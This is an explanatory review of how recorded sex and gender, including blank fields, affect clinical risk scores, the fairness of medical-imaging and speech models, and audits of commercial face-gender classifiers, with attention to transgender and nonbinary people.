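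Programmers often turn the sex field into a number with a rule such as "1 if female, otherwise 0". This rule gives 0 to M, X and a blank field alike. A 68-year-old woman with no other risk factors should score 2 on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a stroke-risk score. If her sex field is blank, she scores 1, the same as a man her age with no other risk factors. A clinic that offers anticoagulants to everyone with 2 points or more would not offer them to her.

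Many doctors avoid this by using separate cut-offs for women and men. *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men*, for example, counts a score as high from 3 points for women and 2 for men, which cancels out the extra point. But the score and the cut-off must use the same sex for the patient. A 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 3 and meets the women's cut-off. If the program reads her blank sex field as 0, she scores 2, and a doctor who can see that she is a woman may compare that with 3 and decide her risk is low.

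Missing data can also cause men to be calculated as women. Fujii's *CKDEpi2021.creat*, a function that calculates the kidney equation in the statistical language R, uses 0 for female and 1 for male. If an analyst replaced blanks with 0 before running it, the function would treat every patient whose sex was missing as a woman, and a 50-year-old man's result would fall from 74 to 55. The online calculator in MSD Manuals' *Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation (eGFR) by CKD-EPI Equation with Creatinine, without Race* gives a result only when all inputs are complete, but it also offers only female and male as choices for sex.

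Blank sex fields also distort the effect of sex that a model learns from data. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 women and 6 percent of 1,000 men have a stroke, and the sex field is blank for 200 of the women, 20 of whom have a stroke. If blanks are coded 0, as men are, the 0 group contains 1,200 people and 80 strokes, a rate of 6.7 percent. The measured difference between women and men shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.3, even though every recorded sex is correct.

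### Other ways to handle the blank

Take 500 women and 500 men, and suppose the sex field is blank for 60 of the women and 20 of the men.

| Treatment | The 60 women | The 20 men |
|---|---|---|
| Code blanks as 0, "not female" | Count as men | Count as men |
| Drop the rows | Disappear | Disappear |
| Fill in the most frequent value | Count as men | Count as men |
| Add an "unknown" category | Count as unknown | Count as unknown |

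Dropping the rows mislabels nobody, but it reduces the share of women from 50 to 48 percent. It can also remove a whole group, such as the Facebook users who chose "they". And it only postpones the problem, because the finished model will still be used on patients with blank fields.

The column contains 480 men and 440 women, so filling blanks with the most frequent value records them as men, just as coding them as 0 does. In the hospital dataset MIMIC, where women are the majority, the same rule would record any blanks as women. A developer who reruns it on new data may change the error from one sex to the other without noticing.

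An "unknown" category is usually the most honest choice for training, but the model learns the average risk of everyone whose field is blank, whatever the reason. If ambulance staff leave it blank for unconscious patients, "unknown" will predict death, and the model will overestimate the risk of a healthy patient who declined to answer. With only 80 people in the category, the estimate will also be imprecise. "Unknown" is also a poor category for nonbinary patients, because they have given an answer. Deb and colleagues caution that adding categories may not improve accuracy if the data contain too few people in them.

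A fixed formula such as the stroke score doesn't specify how many points to give when sex is recorded as "unknown". The program can prompt for the missing value or show the results for both male and female. If both results lead to the same treatment, the missing value doesn't affect that patient's treatment.

### A stroke score without sex

In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version of the score, CHA2DS2-VA, that leaves out sex. According to the evidence review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, the society did so because the sex point can complicate decisions and may not suit people who are nonbinary, transgender or taking hormones. The recommendation is based on expert consensus.

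For doctors who already used separate cut-offs for men and women, the change doesn't affect which patients are classified as high risk. A woman with 3 points on the old score has 2 on the new one, and the cut-off for everyone is now 2. But the new score removes errors caused by a blank or wrong entry in the sex field.

The new score also seems to predict strokes about as well as the old one. Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*, compared the two in 126,428 British patients who were not taking anticoagulants. Both were similarly mediocre at ranking patients who had a stroke above those who didn't. Women had more strokes than men only among patients with at least 2 points on the new score, whom doctors would normally treat anyway.

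There is still a case for keeping sex in the score. According to the review, women with atrial fibrillation have a higher stroke risk even after allowing for other factors, and doctors have undertreated them. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* covered 161 patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke. Without the sex point, 11 of the 81 women scored 1 or less, compared with one of the 80 men, which suggests that the remaining items miss something about women's risk. But the sex point would have raised those 11 women's scores to 2 at most, still below the separate cut-off for women, so it would have helped them only in clinics that used a cut-off of 2 for everyone.

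### Averages that hide small groups

Suppose a system makes errors for 2 percent of most users but for 50 percent of a group that makes up 0.5 percent of users, roughly the share of adults who are transgender. The total error rate is

0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 50% = 2.24%.

The problem barely changes the total number of errors, as with the transgender men recorded as F in the earlier example. Among 1,000 test users, the majority will account for about 20 errors and the small group for two or three.

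Reporting the small group's results separately gives only weak evidence when the test set has 1,000 people, because only about five of them will belong to the group. By chance, about one such test set in eight will include two or fewer. If the system is right for all five, a report could correctly say that it was 100 percent accurate for transgender users in the test, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 45 percent. A system with that error rate would get all five right about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5), which is the usual cutoff for ruling out a rate.

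The same calculation gives the number of people a test needs. If the system makes no errors in the test, a developer needs 29 members of the group to show that the error rate is below about 10 percent, and 59 to show that it is below 5 percent. Finding 59 by random sampling would take about 11,800 people. Recruiting members of the group deliberately takes far fewer, and the developer can then weight each group by its real share of the population when calculating the overall error rate.

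The labels also have to be correct, because cisgender users miscoded into the group would make its error rate look lower, just as such miscoding would dilute the smoking rate at Rush.

A useful report therefore gives the number of people and errors in each group, a range of plausible error rates, and a description of what the sex or gender field recorded. If a group is too small to judge, researchers should say so and still publish the counts so that others can pool them. Lamb and colleagues do some of this, stating that their sex data came from assigned sex rather than self-reported gender and that their study was too small to detect differences between subgroups. They found the combined kidney equations equally accurate for men and women and suggest that these may therefore help with transgender patients. But at a rate of 1 in 200, only about six of their 1,167 patients would have been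 transgender, and the data did not identify them.

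## Experiments that vary the gender mix of training data

A neural network, the kind of model behind most image and speech recognition, has millions of adjustable numbers but, unlike the kidney equation, no separate line for women. To learn how the mix of women and men in the training data affects such a model, researchers train it repeatedly on datasets that differ only in that mix. A single model is not enough to measure this effect. Ma and colleagues trained theirs mostly on men's blood-pressure readings, and even separate results for women would not have shown how it would have performed with more women in the data.

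### One model, many training sets

The usual experiment has five steps.

1. Researchers take a collection in which every image or recording comes with the person's recorded sex and a correct answer, such as a diagnosis.
2. They set aside a test set with similar numbers of women and men, and keep those people out of the training data.
3. From the rest they build several training sets of equal size, often ranging from all men to all women.
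4. They train the same model on each set, ideally several times with different random selections of people, to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. They score each trained model separately on the women and the men in the test set.

The training sets need to be the same size because models usually improve with more data. But this means each added image of a woman replaces an image of a man, so the experiment shows how best to divide a fixed number of images, not what happens when a hospital adds women's images to a collection it already has.

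Most of the medical studies score models by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues ran the experiment that most later ones copy or respond to. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 diseases. They trained classifiers on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the images were of women. They gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

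Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. The same happened with a second dataset, CheXpert, and with two other network designs. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the images, models scored significantly lower on that sex, averaged across the diseases, than models trained on a balanced set. Larrazabal and colleagues plot the drop in performance for each disease but give no overall figure.

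At 50 percent, scores for each sex were about as high as when all the training images came from that sex. Replacing half of the women's images with men's therefore caused no drop in women's scores that the experiment could detect. The full collection is 43.5 percent female, so balancing it exactly would probably change little. The results give more reason for concern about collections in which one sex supplies a quarter of the images or fewer.

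### Gaps that no mix closed

For some diseases, the model did worse on women even when Larrazabal and colleagues trained it only on women. One proposed explanation was the shadow that breast tissue casts on the lower lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this shadow also makes X-rays harder for human radiologists to read.

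Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this explanation on the same two collections. They used only one X-ray per patient, because some patients had as many as 184, and trained models on sets with 0, 50 and 100 percent women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models performed better on men at every mix in the first collection, but better on women in CheXpert. If physiological differences caused the gap, the models should at least perform better on the same sex in both collections for the same disease.

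Next they cropped off the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Scores fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. They also trained on one collection and tested on the other. Large gaps in detecting pneumothorax appeared only when the test images came from the first collection, whichever one the model had been trained on. The cause is therefore more likely to be that collection's images or labels than what the model learned about women.

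Label errors are a plausible cause. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports and often turned "no change from previous" into "no finding", which makes a patient with a long-standing disease look healthy. When Weng and colleagues chose a diseased image for each patient who had one, instead of choosing at random, scores rose considerably, especially in the first collection.

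Errors like these can produce a gap by themselves. Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.85 for both sexes, and a share *q* of the images labelled healthy actually show the disease. When the comparison uses one of those images, the model has to rank two diseased images, and the result is a coin toss. The measured AUC is then

(1 − *q*) × 0.85 + *q* × 0.5.

If *q* is 5 percent for men and 20 percent for women, the measured values are 0.83 and 0.78. This gap comes from the test labels, so changing the mix of the training data would not remove it. Weng and colleagues list label errors, recording quality and other differences between the groups as possible causes, but they do not establish that women's labels are worse.

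*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a model did better on men's X-rays in three collections, with a smaller gap in the two that were more evenly balanced between men and women. That fits the idea that balance helps, but nobody changed the mix on purpose, and the collections also differ in their patients, equipment and labels.

### Equal numbers, unequal disease rates

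Larrazabal and colleagues gave the men and women in their training data the same number of cases of each disease, though hospital data are rarely balanced this way. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of men and women and varied how many of each were ill. They used images of the calf muscle, made with light and ultrasound, to detect narrowed leg arteries in 147 people.

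Every training set had 24 men and 24 women, and half of the 48 people were ill. In one version the illness was equally common in both sexes, and in others it was two or five times as common in men. In the most extreme version, all 24 men were ill and all 24 women were healthy. In that version, a model can get every training example right by learning to tell men from women, without learning anything about arteries.

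The model could do this because sex was nearly as easy to detect in the calf images as the disease. A model trained to recognise sex reached an AUC of 0.75, and one trained to recognise the disease reached 0.79. When Knopp and colleagues tested the model trained on the extreme version on a set in which men and women were equally often ill, its AUC fell by 0.21. As the imbalance grew, models also tended to miss the disease more in women than in men. The test sets had only 24 people and the uncertainty ranges are wide (0.52 to 0.94 for recognising sex), so the exact figures may not hold up. The mechanism is clear, though, and counting the men and women in the dataset would not reveal it.

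### Brains, kidneys and skin

In some experiments, a model's results for one sex improved more with training data from the other sex than with data from its own. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained two kinds of model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The first, logistic regression, was a simple formula that weighed age, brain size and the volumes of two brain regions the researchers had chosen. The second was a neural network that received the whole scan. Each training set, including the part used for tuning, had 379 people, and the share of women varied between sets from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25.

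The mix had no detectable effect on the simple formula, which also beat the network. The network generally did better on both men and women when more of its training data came from women, but the effect was statistically significant only on a harder task, separating patients whose mild impairment became Alzheimer's within five years from those whose impairment stayed stable. Petersen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that women may receive the diagnosis when their brains show less damage than men's, which would make their scans more useful for training.

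*Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that another model for the same disease also did better on women, although its training data were balanced by sex.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, using scans of only men or only women. In one dataset, the model trained on men outlined women's left kidneys better than the model trained on women did. In the other, men's kidneys were outlined about 6 percent worse when the training data were all female. Čevora and colleagues think the explanation is variety in the training data. In the second dataset, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 millilitres for men and 69 for women, so a model trained on men learned from a wider range of kidneys.

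The most detailed recent version of the experiment is about skin cancer. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues compared seven mixes, with women making up 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100 percent. They balanced each set by age and number of malignant lesions, and trained on five random selections per mix.

| Women in the training data | Basic model did better on |
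|---|---|
| 0, 5 or 25 percent | Men |
| 50, 75 or 95 percent | Neither |
| 100 percent | Women, by a smaller margin |

Raumanns and colleagues conclude that sex gaps arise mainly from imbalance. Their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because imbalance alone should hurt whichever sex is underrepresented. When men were 5 percent of the data, the models did as well on men as on women, but when women were 5 percent, the models did clearly worse on women. Raumanns and colleagues had too few runs to test for significance, so small differences between the mixes may be chance. For women, the practical lesson is still the same as in the chest X-ray experiment, since the gap was gone once half the patients were women.

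*Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025), another experiment with varied sex ratios, also found that a neural network performed significantly differently on men and women. A logistic regression did about as well as the network overall.

### Predicting when the mix will matter

Balancing a dataset can mean discarding images or paying for new ones, so it helps to know in advance whether it is worth doing. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues split their data in many ways, including by sex, age, and the type or source of the image, and trained models on eleven mixes for each split. For some splits the mix made no difference. For others, accuracy for a group rose by as much as 14 percentage points as its share of the training data went from 0 to 100%. Groups that were scarce in the original data, or on which the model did badly,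 did not reliably gain more from extra examples.

Alloula and colleagues offer another predictor. A network first turns an image into a long list of numbers, and its last layer then reads the answer from that list. If women's and men's images produce similar lists whenever they have the same diagnosis, the last layer can't treat the two groups very differently, whatever mix it learned from. They measure the difference between the groups by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If that distance is at most ε and they retrain only the last layer on two different mixes, then under their assumptions

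change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

With ε at 0.02 and a change in overall accuracy of 1 point, for example, women's accuracy can change by at most 5 points.

They then tried the idea on two large radiology models, each already trained on more than a million images. The lists differed most between images from different procedures or camera angles, and least between men's and women's images. As predicted, balancing the retraining data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

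This is consistent with the chest X-ray result of 2020. Larrazabal and colleagues retrained the entire network, and when Alloula and colleagues retrained entire networks or trained them from scratch, the effects of the mix were up to ten times as large. A model already trained on data from many women is harmed less by retraining on data from few. Alloula and colleagues also warn that people could misuse their result as an excuse not to collect data about marginalised groups.

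### Equal scores, unequal errors

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital needs a yes or no, which requires a cutoff score. If a model scores women slightly higher than men, by the same amount whether they are healthy or ill, the AUC is identical for both sexes. With a single cutoff, though, women get more false alarms and men more missed diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues found that the gender mix of the training data seemed to affect accuracy, which depends on a cutoff, more than it affected the AUC.

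*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined these differences with 133 models and more than 700,000 images, but did not vary the share of women in the training data. Among its chest X-ray models, AUC differed significantly between women and men in only one dataset. The clearest evidence on cutoffs concerns race. In one hospital, none of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 107 had a significant racial difference in false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. The pattern was the same in models whose first training stage used racially balanced data.

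Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers check the cutoff for each group before retraining a model. Separate cutoffs for women and men would have the same weakness as they did with the old stroke score, because they depend on a correct entry in the sex field.

### Speech recognition

Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on speech recognition software, usually measuring the word error rate, which is roughly the percentage of words the software gets wrong. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019), in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, had found that women were under-represented in French radio and television recordings and that the software recognised their speech less well. The gap could disappear for people used to speaking in the media if there was enough data from them. It was therefore unclear how much of the gap was due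 to the shortage of women's speech in the data and how much to who the speakers were.

To separate the two, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier trained a speech recogniser from scratch on different gender mixes of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings (*Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, 2021). ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues did the same with eleven mixes, but instead of starting from scratch they retrained Whisper, a model that had already learned from a large amount of speech (*Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, 2025). The table gives the word error rates, in percent, for the mixes that both teams tried.

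| Women in the training data | From scratch (2021), women | From scratch (2021), men | Whisper (2025), women | Whisper (2025), men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 11.0 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 10.9 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

The two teams used different test recordings, so error rates can be fairly compared only within each experiment. In the 2021 experiment, leaving women out of the training data sharply raised the error rate on women's speech, though the all-men and all-women sets were also smaller than the others, which may account for some of the increase. When women made up between 30 and 70 percent of the training data, the overall error rate did not change significantly. In the 2025 experiment, leaving women out of the retraining data did not visibly raise the error rate on their speech,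 as one would expect for a model already trained on many women's voices. Before any retraining, Whisper made errors on 11.7 percent of women's words and 9.1 percent of men's.

The choice of speakers mattered about as much as the gender mix. Garnerin and colleagues built two training sets that were both half women but had different readers, and the models trained on them had overall error rates of 9.3 and 7.7 percent. That difference is as large as the average gap in error rate between women and men in the same two models.

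It also casts doubt on the main recommendation from 2025, when ElGhazaly and colleagues concluded that the best results come with 60 to 70 percent women. In their figures, the overall error rate rises from 7.6 percent at 70 percent women to 9.9 percent at 80 percent, with no obvious reason for so small a change in the mix to matter so much. They report one set of results per mix, on a test set of 33 speakers, so chance differences in who was in each training set could explain most of the jumps. Their pitch measurements are more informative, showing that training sets dominated by men had few high voices and those dominated by women had few low ones.

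### Leaving the field out

Deleting the sex field before training does not always stop a model from treating women and men differently. The chest X-ray networks showed gaps even though they never received that field. Researchers used it only to build the training sets and sort the results.

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the cues in everyday photographs that let a model tell pictures labelled "female" from those labelled "male". They trained a model on two widely used image collections, in which the labels reflect perceived gender, then removed more and more of each picture and retrained it. The results for one collection, COCO, were as follows.

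| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 0.93 |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 0.80 |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 0.75 |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 0.75 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The picture's average red, green and blue | 0.58 |

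An image's average colour probably helps predict gender because many of the men were photographed on grassy sports fields and many of the women in close-up. Skateboards and ties pointed to men, and handbags and hair driers to women. A model guessing "female" from such cues is detecting what photographers and collectors put in the frame, which Meister and colleagues stress is not gender in any meaningful sense.

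Each cue is weak, but a model can combine them. If each cue pointed to the right label 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of 11 independent cues would be right about 75 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 would be right about 98 percent. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but removing a few of them won't stop a model from inferring gender. Meister and colleagues note that tables of data also contain indirect cues to gender. In a hospital record, a prescription or a screening appointment could reveal a patient's gender even after the letter recording it is deleted.

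How easily a model can predict sex depends on the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports that sex is especially hard to predict from photographs of the back of the eye. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of cues doesn't prove that a model built for another purpose uses them. The calf-muscle experiment is better evidence of such use, because the disease model failed in the way one would expect if it had been relying on sex.

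Some methods try to remove gender cues. Meister and colleagues examined one that masks the parts of a picture that reveal gender, and found that 77 percent of the masked pixels were in the background, where they may be needed to recognise objects. Raumanns and colleagues tried a milder version, penalising their skin cancer model when the patient's sex could be inferred from its internal representations. This narrowed or closed the gaps between the sexes when the training set was balanced or mostly female, but helped less when it was mostly male, where women needed it most.

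Deleting the field also makes the problem harder to find, because researchers need it to build the training mixes and to score women and men separately. Čevora and colleagues contacted the owners of 13 public CT datasets and obtained patients' demographic details for only three. Raumanns and colleagues had to discard 804 of the 2,298 records in one of their outside test sets because the sex was missing.

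A sensible compromise is to keep the field out of the model's inputs unless it improves the result, and to store it separately for testing. This protects patients from the errors that a blank or wrong entry causes in a formula. The model may still infer sex, but the developer can use the stored field to check whether that does harm.

### Two sexes in every experiment

None of these experiments includes a transgender or nonbinary group. Garnerin and colleagues write that LibriSpeech has no mention of nonbinary speakers and call their own two categories reductive. Feeney and colleagues found that for two of their six heart-scan datasets, the only information on sex or gender in the hospital records was a two-value sex entry.

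The data almost certainly include transgender people. If 1 in 200 patients in the first chest X-ray collection is transgender, there are about 150 of them, all recorded as male or female. That is too few for the averages to show whether the model works badly for them.

Repeating the experiment for transgender patients with a training set of 379 people, the size Petersen and colleagues used, would require about 95 transgender patients to make up a quarter of the set. If 1 in 200 patients is transgender, finding that many would take the records of about 19,000 people who had the same kind of scan, with both gender identity and sex assigned at birth recorded. Few hospitals could supply those records.

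The speech and kidney experiments also suggest an approach that doesn't depend on gender labels. Garnerin and colleagues suspect that the software does best on voices similar to those it was trained on, and they propose measuring the range of voices in a dataset, for example by pitch and speaking rate. Čevora and colleagues recommend measuring the range of organ shapes and volumes. Training recordings that covered the full range of pitch would probably also help a transgender woman with a low voice, without requiring her to state her gender. But developers could not tell from pitch alone whether the software still made more errors for transgender speakers, and would need to recruit some to find out.

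## Tests of systems that classify faces and bodies

Researchers audit a commercial product by sending it pictures of people, comparing its answers with what they know about those people, and counting the mistakes. They can't change its training data and watch what happens, as they can with models they train themselves, because the company keeps the model and its data to itself. Two early audits of software that labels faces as male or female used different evidence for the right answers and found different problems.

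### Portraits of 1,270 members of parliament

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited gender classification services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. A developer sends the service a photo and gets back the label "male" or "female" to use in an app or an advertising screen. None of the three companies documented how accurate its labels were on any standard test.

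Existing collections of test photos included few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection, they made up 4.4 percent of the people, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers treated the three lightest types as "lighter" and the three darkest as "darker". The table gives each service's error rate for each group.

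| Group | Share of the test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Buolamwini and Gebru derive these rates from what they call the positive predictive value, which normally means the share of a service's "female" answers that are correct. Their totals instead fit the share of women whom the service labelled female. For example, IBM's error rates, applied to about 271 darker-skinned women and 318 darker-skinned men, give 132 errors. That is 22.4 percent of the 589 people, which matches the paper's rate for darker-skinned people.

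The overall score depends heavily on who is in the test. If Microsoft's service had these error rates on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people, its total error rate would be about 2.2 percent instead of 6.3 percent. A company that tested only on such a collection could truthfully report 98 percent accuracy for software that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

The higher error rate for darker-skinned women is unlikely to come mainly from photo quality, although the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and the people had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no errors there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The South African sample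 included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their perfect score is weaker evidence.

Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a woman, that were rare in the training photos. They could not check this, because no company disclosed what it had trained on.

### What two labels could not reveal

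Buolamwini and Gebru used each person's name, title and appearance to decide the correct label for their portrait. They describe these labels as perceived gender and acknowledge that a male/female scheme does not address transgender identities. They found nothing in the companies' documentation showing whether "female" meant a gender identity or a biological sex.

This design is good at finding a group within the two categories for whom the software works badly, but it can't find people the categories leave out. If the annotators took a nonbinary member of parliament for a woman and the software agreed, the audit would count the answer as correct. If a transgender man had the title "Mr" and the software labelled him female, the audit would add one error to the men's total, indistinguishable from the others. By the usual estimate that 1 in 200 people are transgender, only about six of the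 1,270 people would be, too few to affect the averages much.

### Seven hashtags

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker counted a classification as correct when it matched the person's own description of themselves. They first reviewed the documentation and public demonstrations of ten services. Eight returned a gender, and all eight had only two possible values. Clarifai, a small American company, was the only one to avoid "male" and "female". It called its feature "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which is a fairer description of what a photo can show.

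They then tested five services on 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags chosen by the people posting. They kept only clear, unfiltered photos of a single face with at least three quarters of it visible, conditions that favoured the software. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from four of the services. The fifth, Google's, did not classify gender, and Scheuerman and colleagues used it only for another part of the study.

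| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| #genderqueer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 350 photos per group, chance could move one of these percentages by about five points. The gap in accuracy between #man and #transman ranges from 22 points at Clarifai to 34 at Amazon, which labelled 134 of the 350 trans men as female. Three of the four services did much better on trans women than on trans men, while Clarifai did about equally badly on both. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the training photos of men were less varied than those of women, so the software learned to recognise a narrower range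 of faces as male. Their explanation fits the results, but they never saw the training data.

Across all four services and both transgender groups, 21 percent of the answers were wrong. *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, published by the researchers' university, CU Boulder, overstates the error rate for transgender people as more than one third. Only Amazon's result for trans men was that high.

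### Why the score for nonbinary people was zero

The researchers entered the 0 percent figures in the table without counting, because each service could return only its two labels and so no answer about a nonbinary person could be correct.

Kairos, another American company, returned one confidence score for male and one for female, and the two always added up to 1. Software built this way picks the higher score, even if the two are nearly equal, so the winning score is never below 0.5. Clarifai labelled one photo of a young woman beside a statue feminine, with scores of 0.500002 for feminine and 0.49997 for masculine. Microsoft and Face++ returned no scores with their labels, so developers could not tell a borderline face from a clear one.

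Some of the people in the photos had stated their gender plainly. An agender person (someone who has no gender) wore a T-shirt that read "not cis". Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft labelled this person male, and Amazon labelled them female. One genderqueer user wrote in capitals that people should not call them "girl" or "she", but every service that returned a gender labelled them female.

Amazon's results are representative of the others. Its service correctly classified about 97 percent of the #man and #woman photos, 87 percent when the two transgender groups are included, and 50 percent of all 2,450 photos. The last figure is a poor estimate of accuracy in the general public, where each of the other five groups makes up a much smaller share than it does here. But a tester who used only the #man and #woman photos would have no reason to suspect that accuracy was lower for the other groups.

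Training on more varied photos might narrow the accuracy gap for trans men and women. It could not raise the zero accuracy for nonbinary people, because the software cannot give "nonbinary" as an answer. Adding that answer would create a new problem, since nonbinary people do not share a particular look. The software would probably learn to recognise androgyny and then apply the label to many short-haired women. Scheuerman and colleagues also warn that software able to identify transgender people could help those who want to harm them.

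### How much a hashtag proves

A hashtag is better evidence of someone's gender identity than a stranger's guess, but it is still imprecise. Many of the posts had two or more of the seven hashtags. A trans man may well use #man, so the #man photos are not a cisgender group, although the university's summary describes them as one. Some people who use #transman are also nonbinary, and "male" may not be the right label for them. If the #man photos include trans men, the table slightly understates the software's score on cisgender men, and therefore the gap between cisgender and transgender men.

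Selection probably matters more, and it could bias the result in the opposite direction. Several captions described distress about the person's appearance, and at least one mentioned going back on testosterone after months without it. People may use #transman most while their bodies are changing and less often later, when strangers readily take them for men. In that case, the 70.5 percent figure would underestimate how well the software does on trans men in general. Testing this would require an audit that recruits transgender people some other way.

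Neither audit measured how well people would have done. Software of this kind usually learns from photos that human annotators have labelled by appearance, so it may be copying their mistakes. If strangers shown the same 350 photos had taken 30 percent of the trans men for women, the software would be no worse than they were. Whether it does worse than people hardly matters to a trans man turned away from a men's changing room, but it matters a great deal to a developer deciding what to fix, because software that does as badly as people can't improve by learning from their labels.

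Scheuerman and colleagues did not record skin type, so nobody can combine the two audits to see how the software treats, for example, darker-skinned trans women. They cite Muthukumar and colleagues, who found that hair length and skin type did not predict whether the software would be right, and that the lips, eyes and cheeks best predicted its answer. This is consistent with the software responding to make-up. The software can also misclassify cisgender people. Scheuerman, a man with long hair, submitted his own picture, and half of the services labelled him female.

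### What transgender people told interviewers

Error rates do not measure how people regard the errors. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of them technology designers, about automatic gender recognition. Their attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as their gender, and they worried about privacy and the harm of being misgendered by a machine.

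Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they do show that better accuracy would answer only some of the objections, since software that always classified a trans man correctly would still be doing so without asking him. Scheuerman and colleagues report that participants also discussed whether a correct label might be affirming for trans men and women. In the Instagram photos, one trans woman who had written about her distress that day got the labels "lady" from Microsoft and "girl" from Clarifai. Another, who had spent an hour getting ready and was then addressed as "sir" in a shop, got "male" from three of the services.

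### Airport body scanners

Airport scanner software also used to depend on a gender label, but a person supplied it. The US Transportation Security Administration's passenger guide, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, explains that an officer pressed a button for male or female as each passenger stepped into the scanner, judging by how the passenger presented. The software checked the scan for anything unexpected on a body of that sex and marked those areas on an outline that was the same for everyone. A marked area could lead to a pat-down.

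For some passengers, neither button was right. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a transgender and nonbinary design scholar, knew before walking through the scanner at Detroit's airport that it would raise an alarm. The software would flag the chest if the officer pressed "male" and the groin if the officer pressed "female". The alarm would sound even if the officer made no mistake, much as the face services always gave a nonbinary person's photo a wrong label. An officer on a busy shift could also press the wrong button for a cisgender passenger, but that would be a simple error, like a clerk's mistake on a form.

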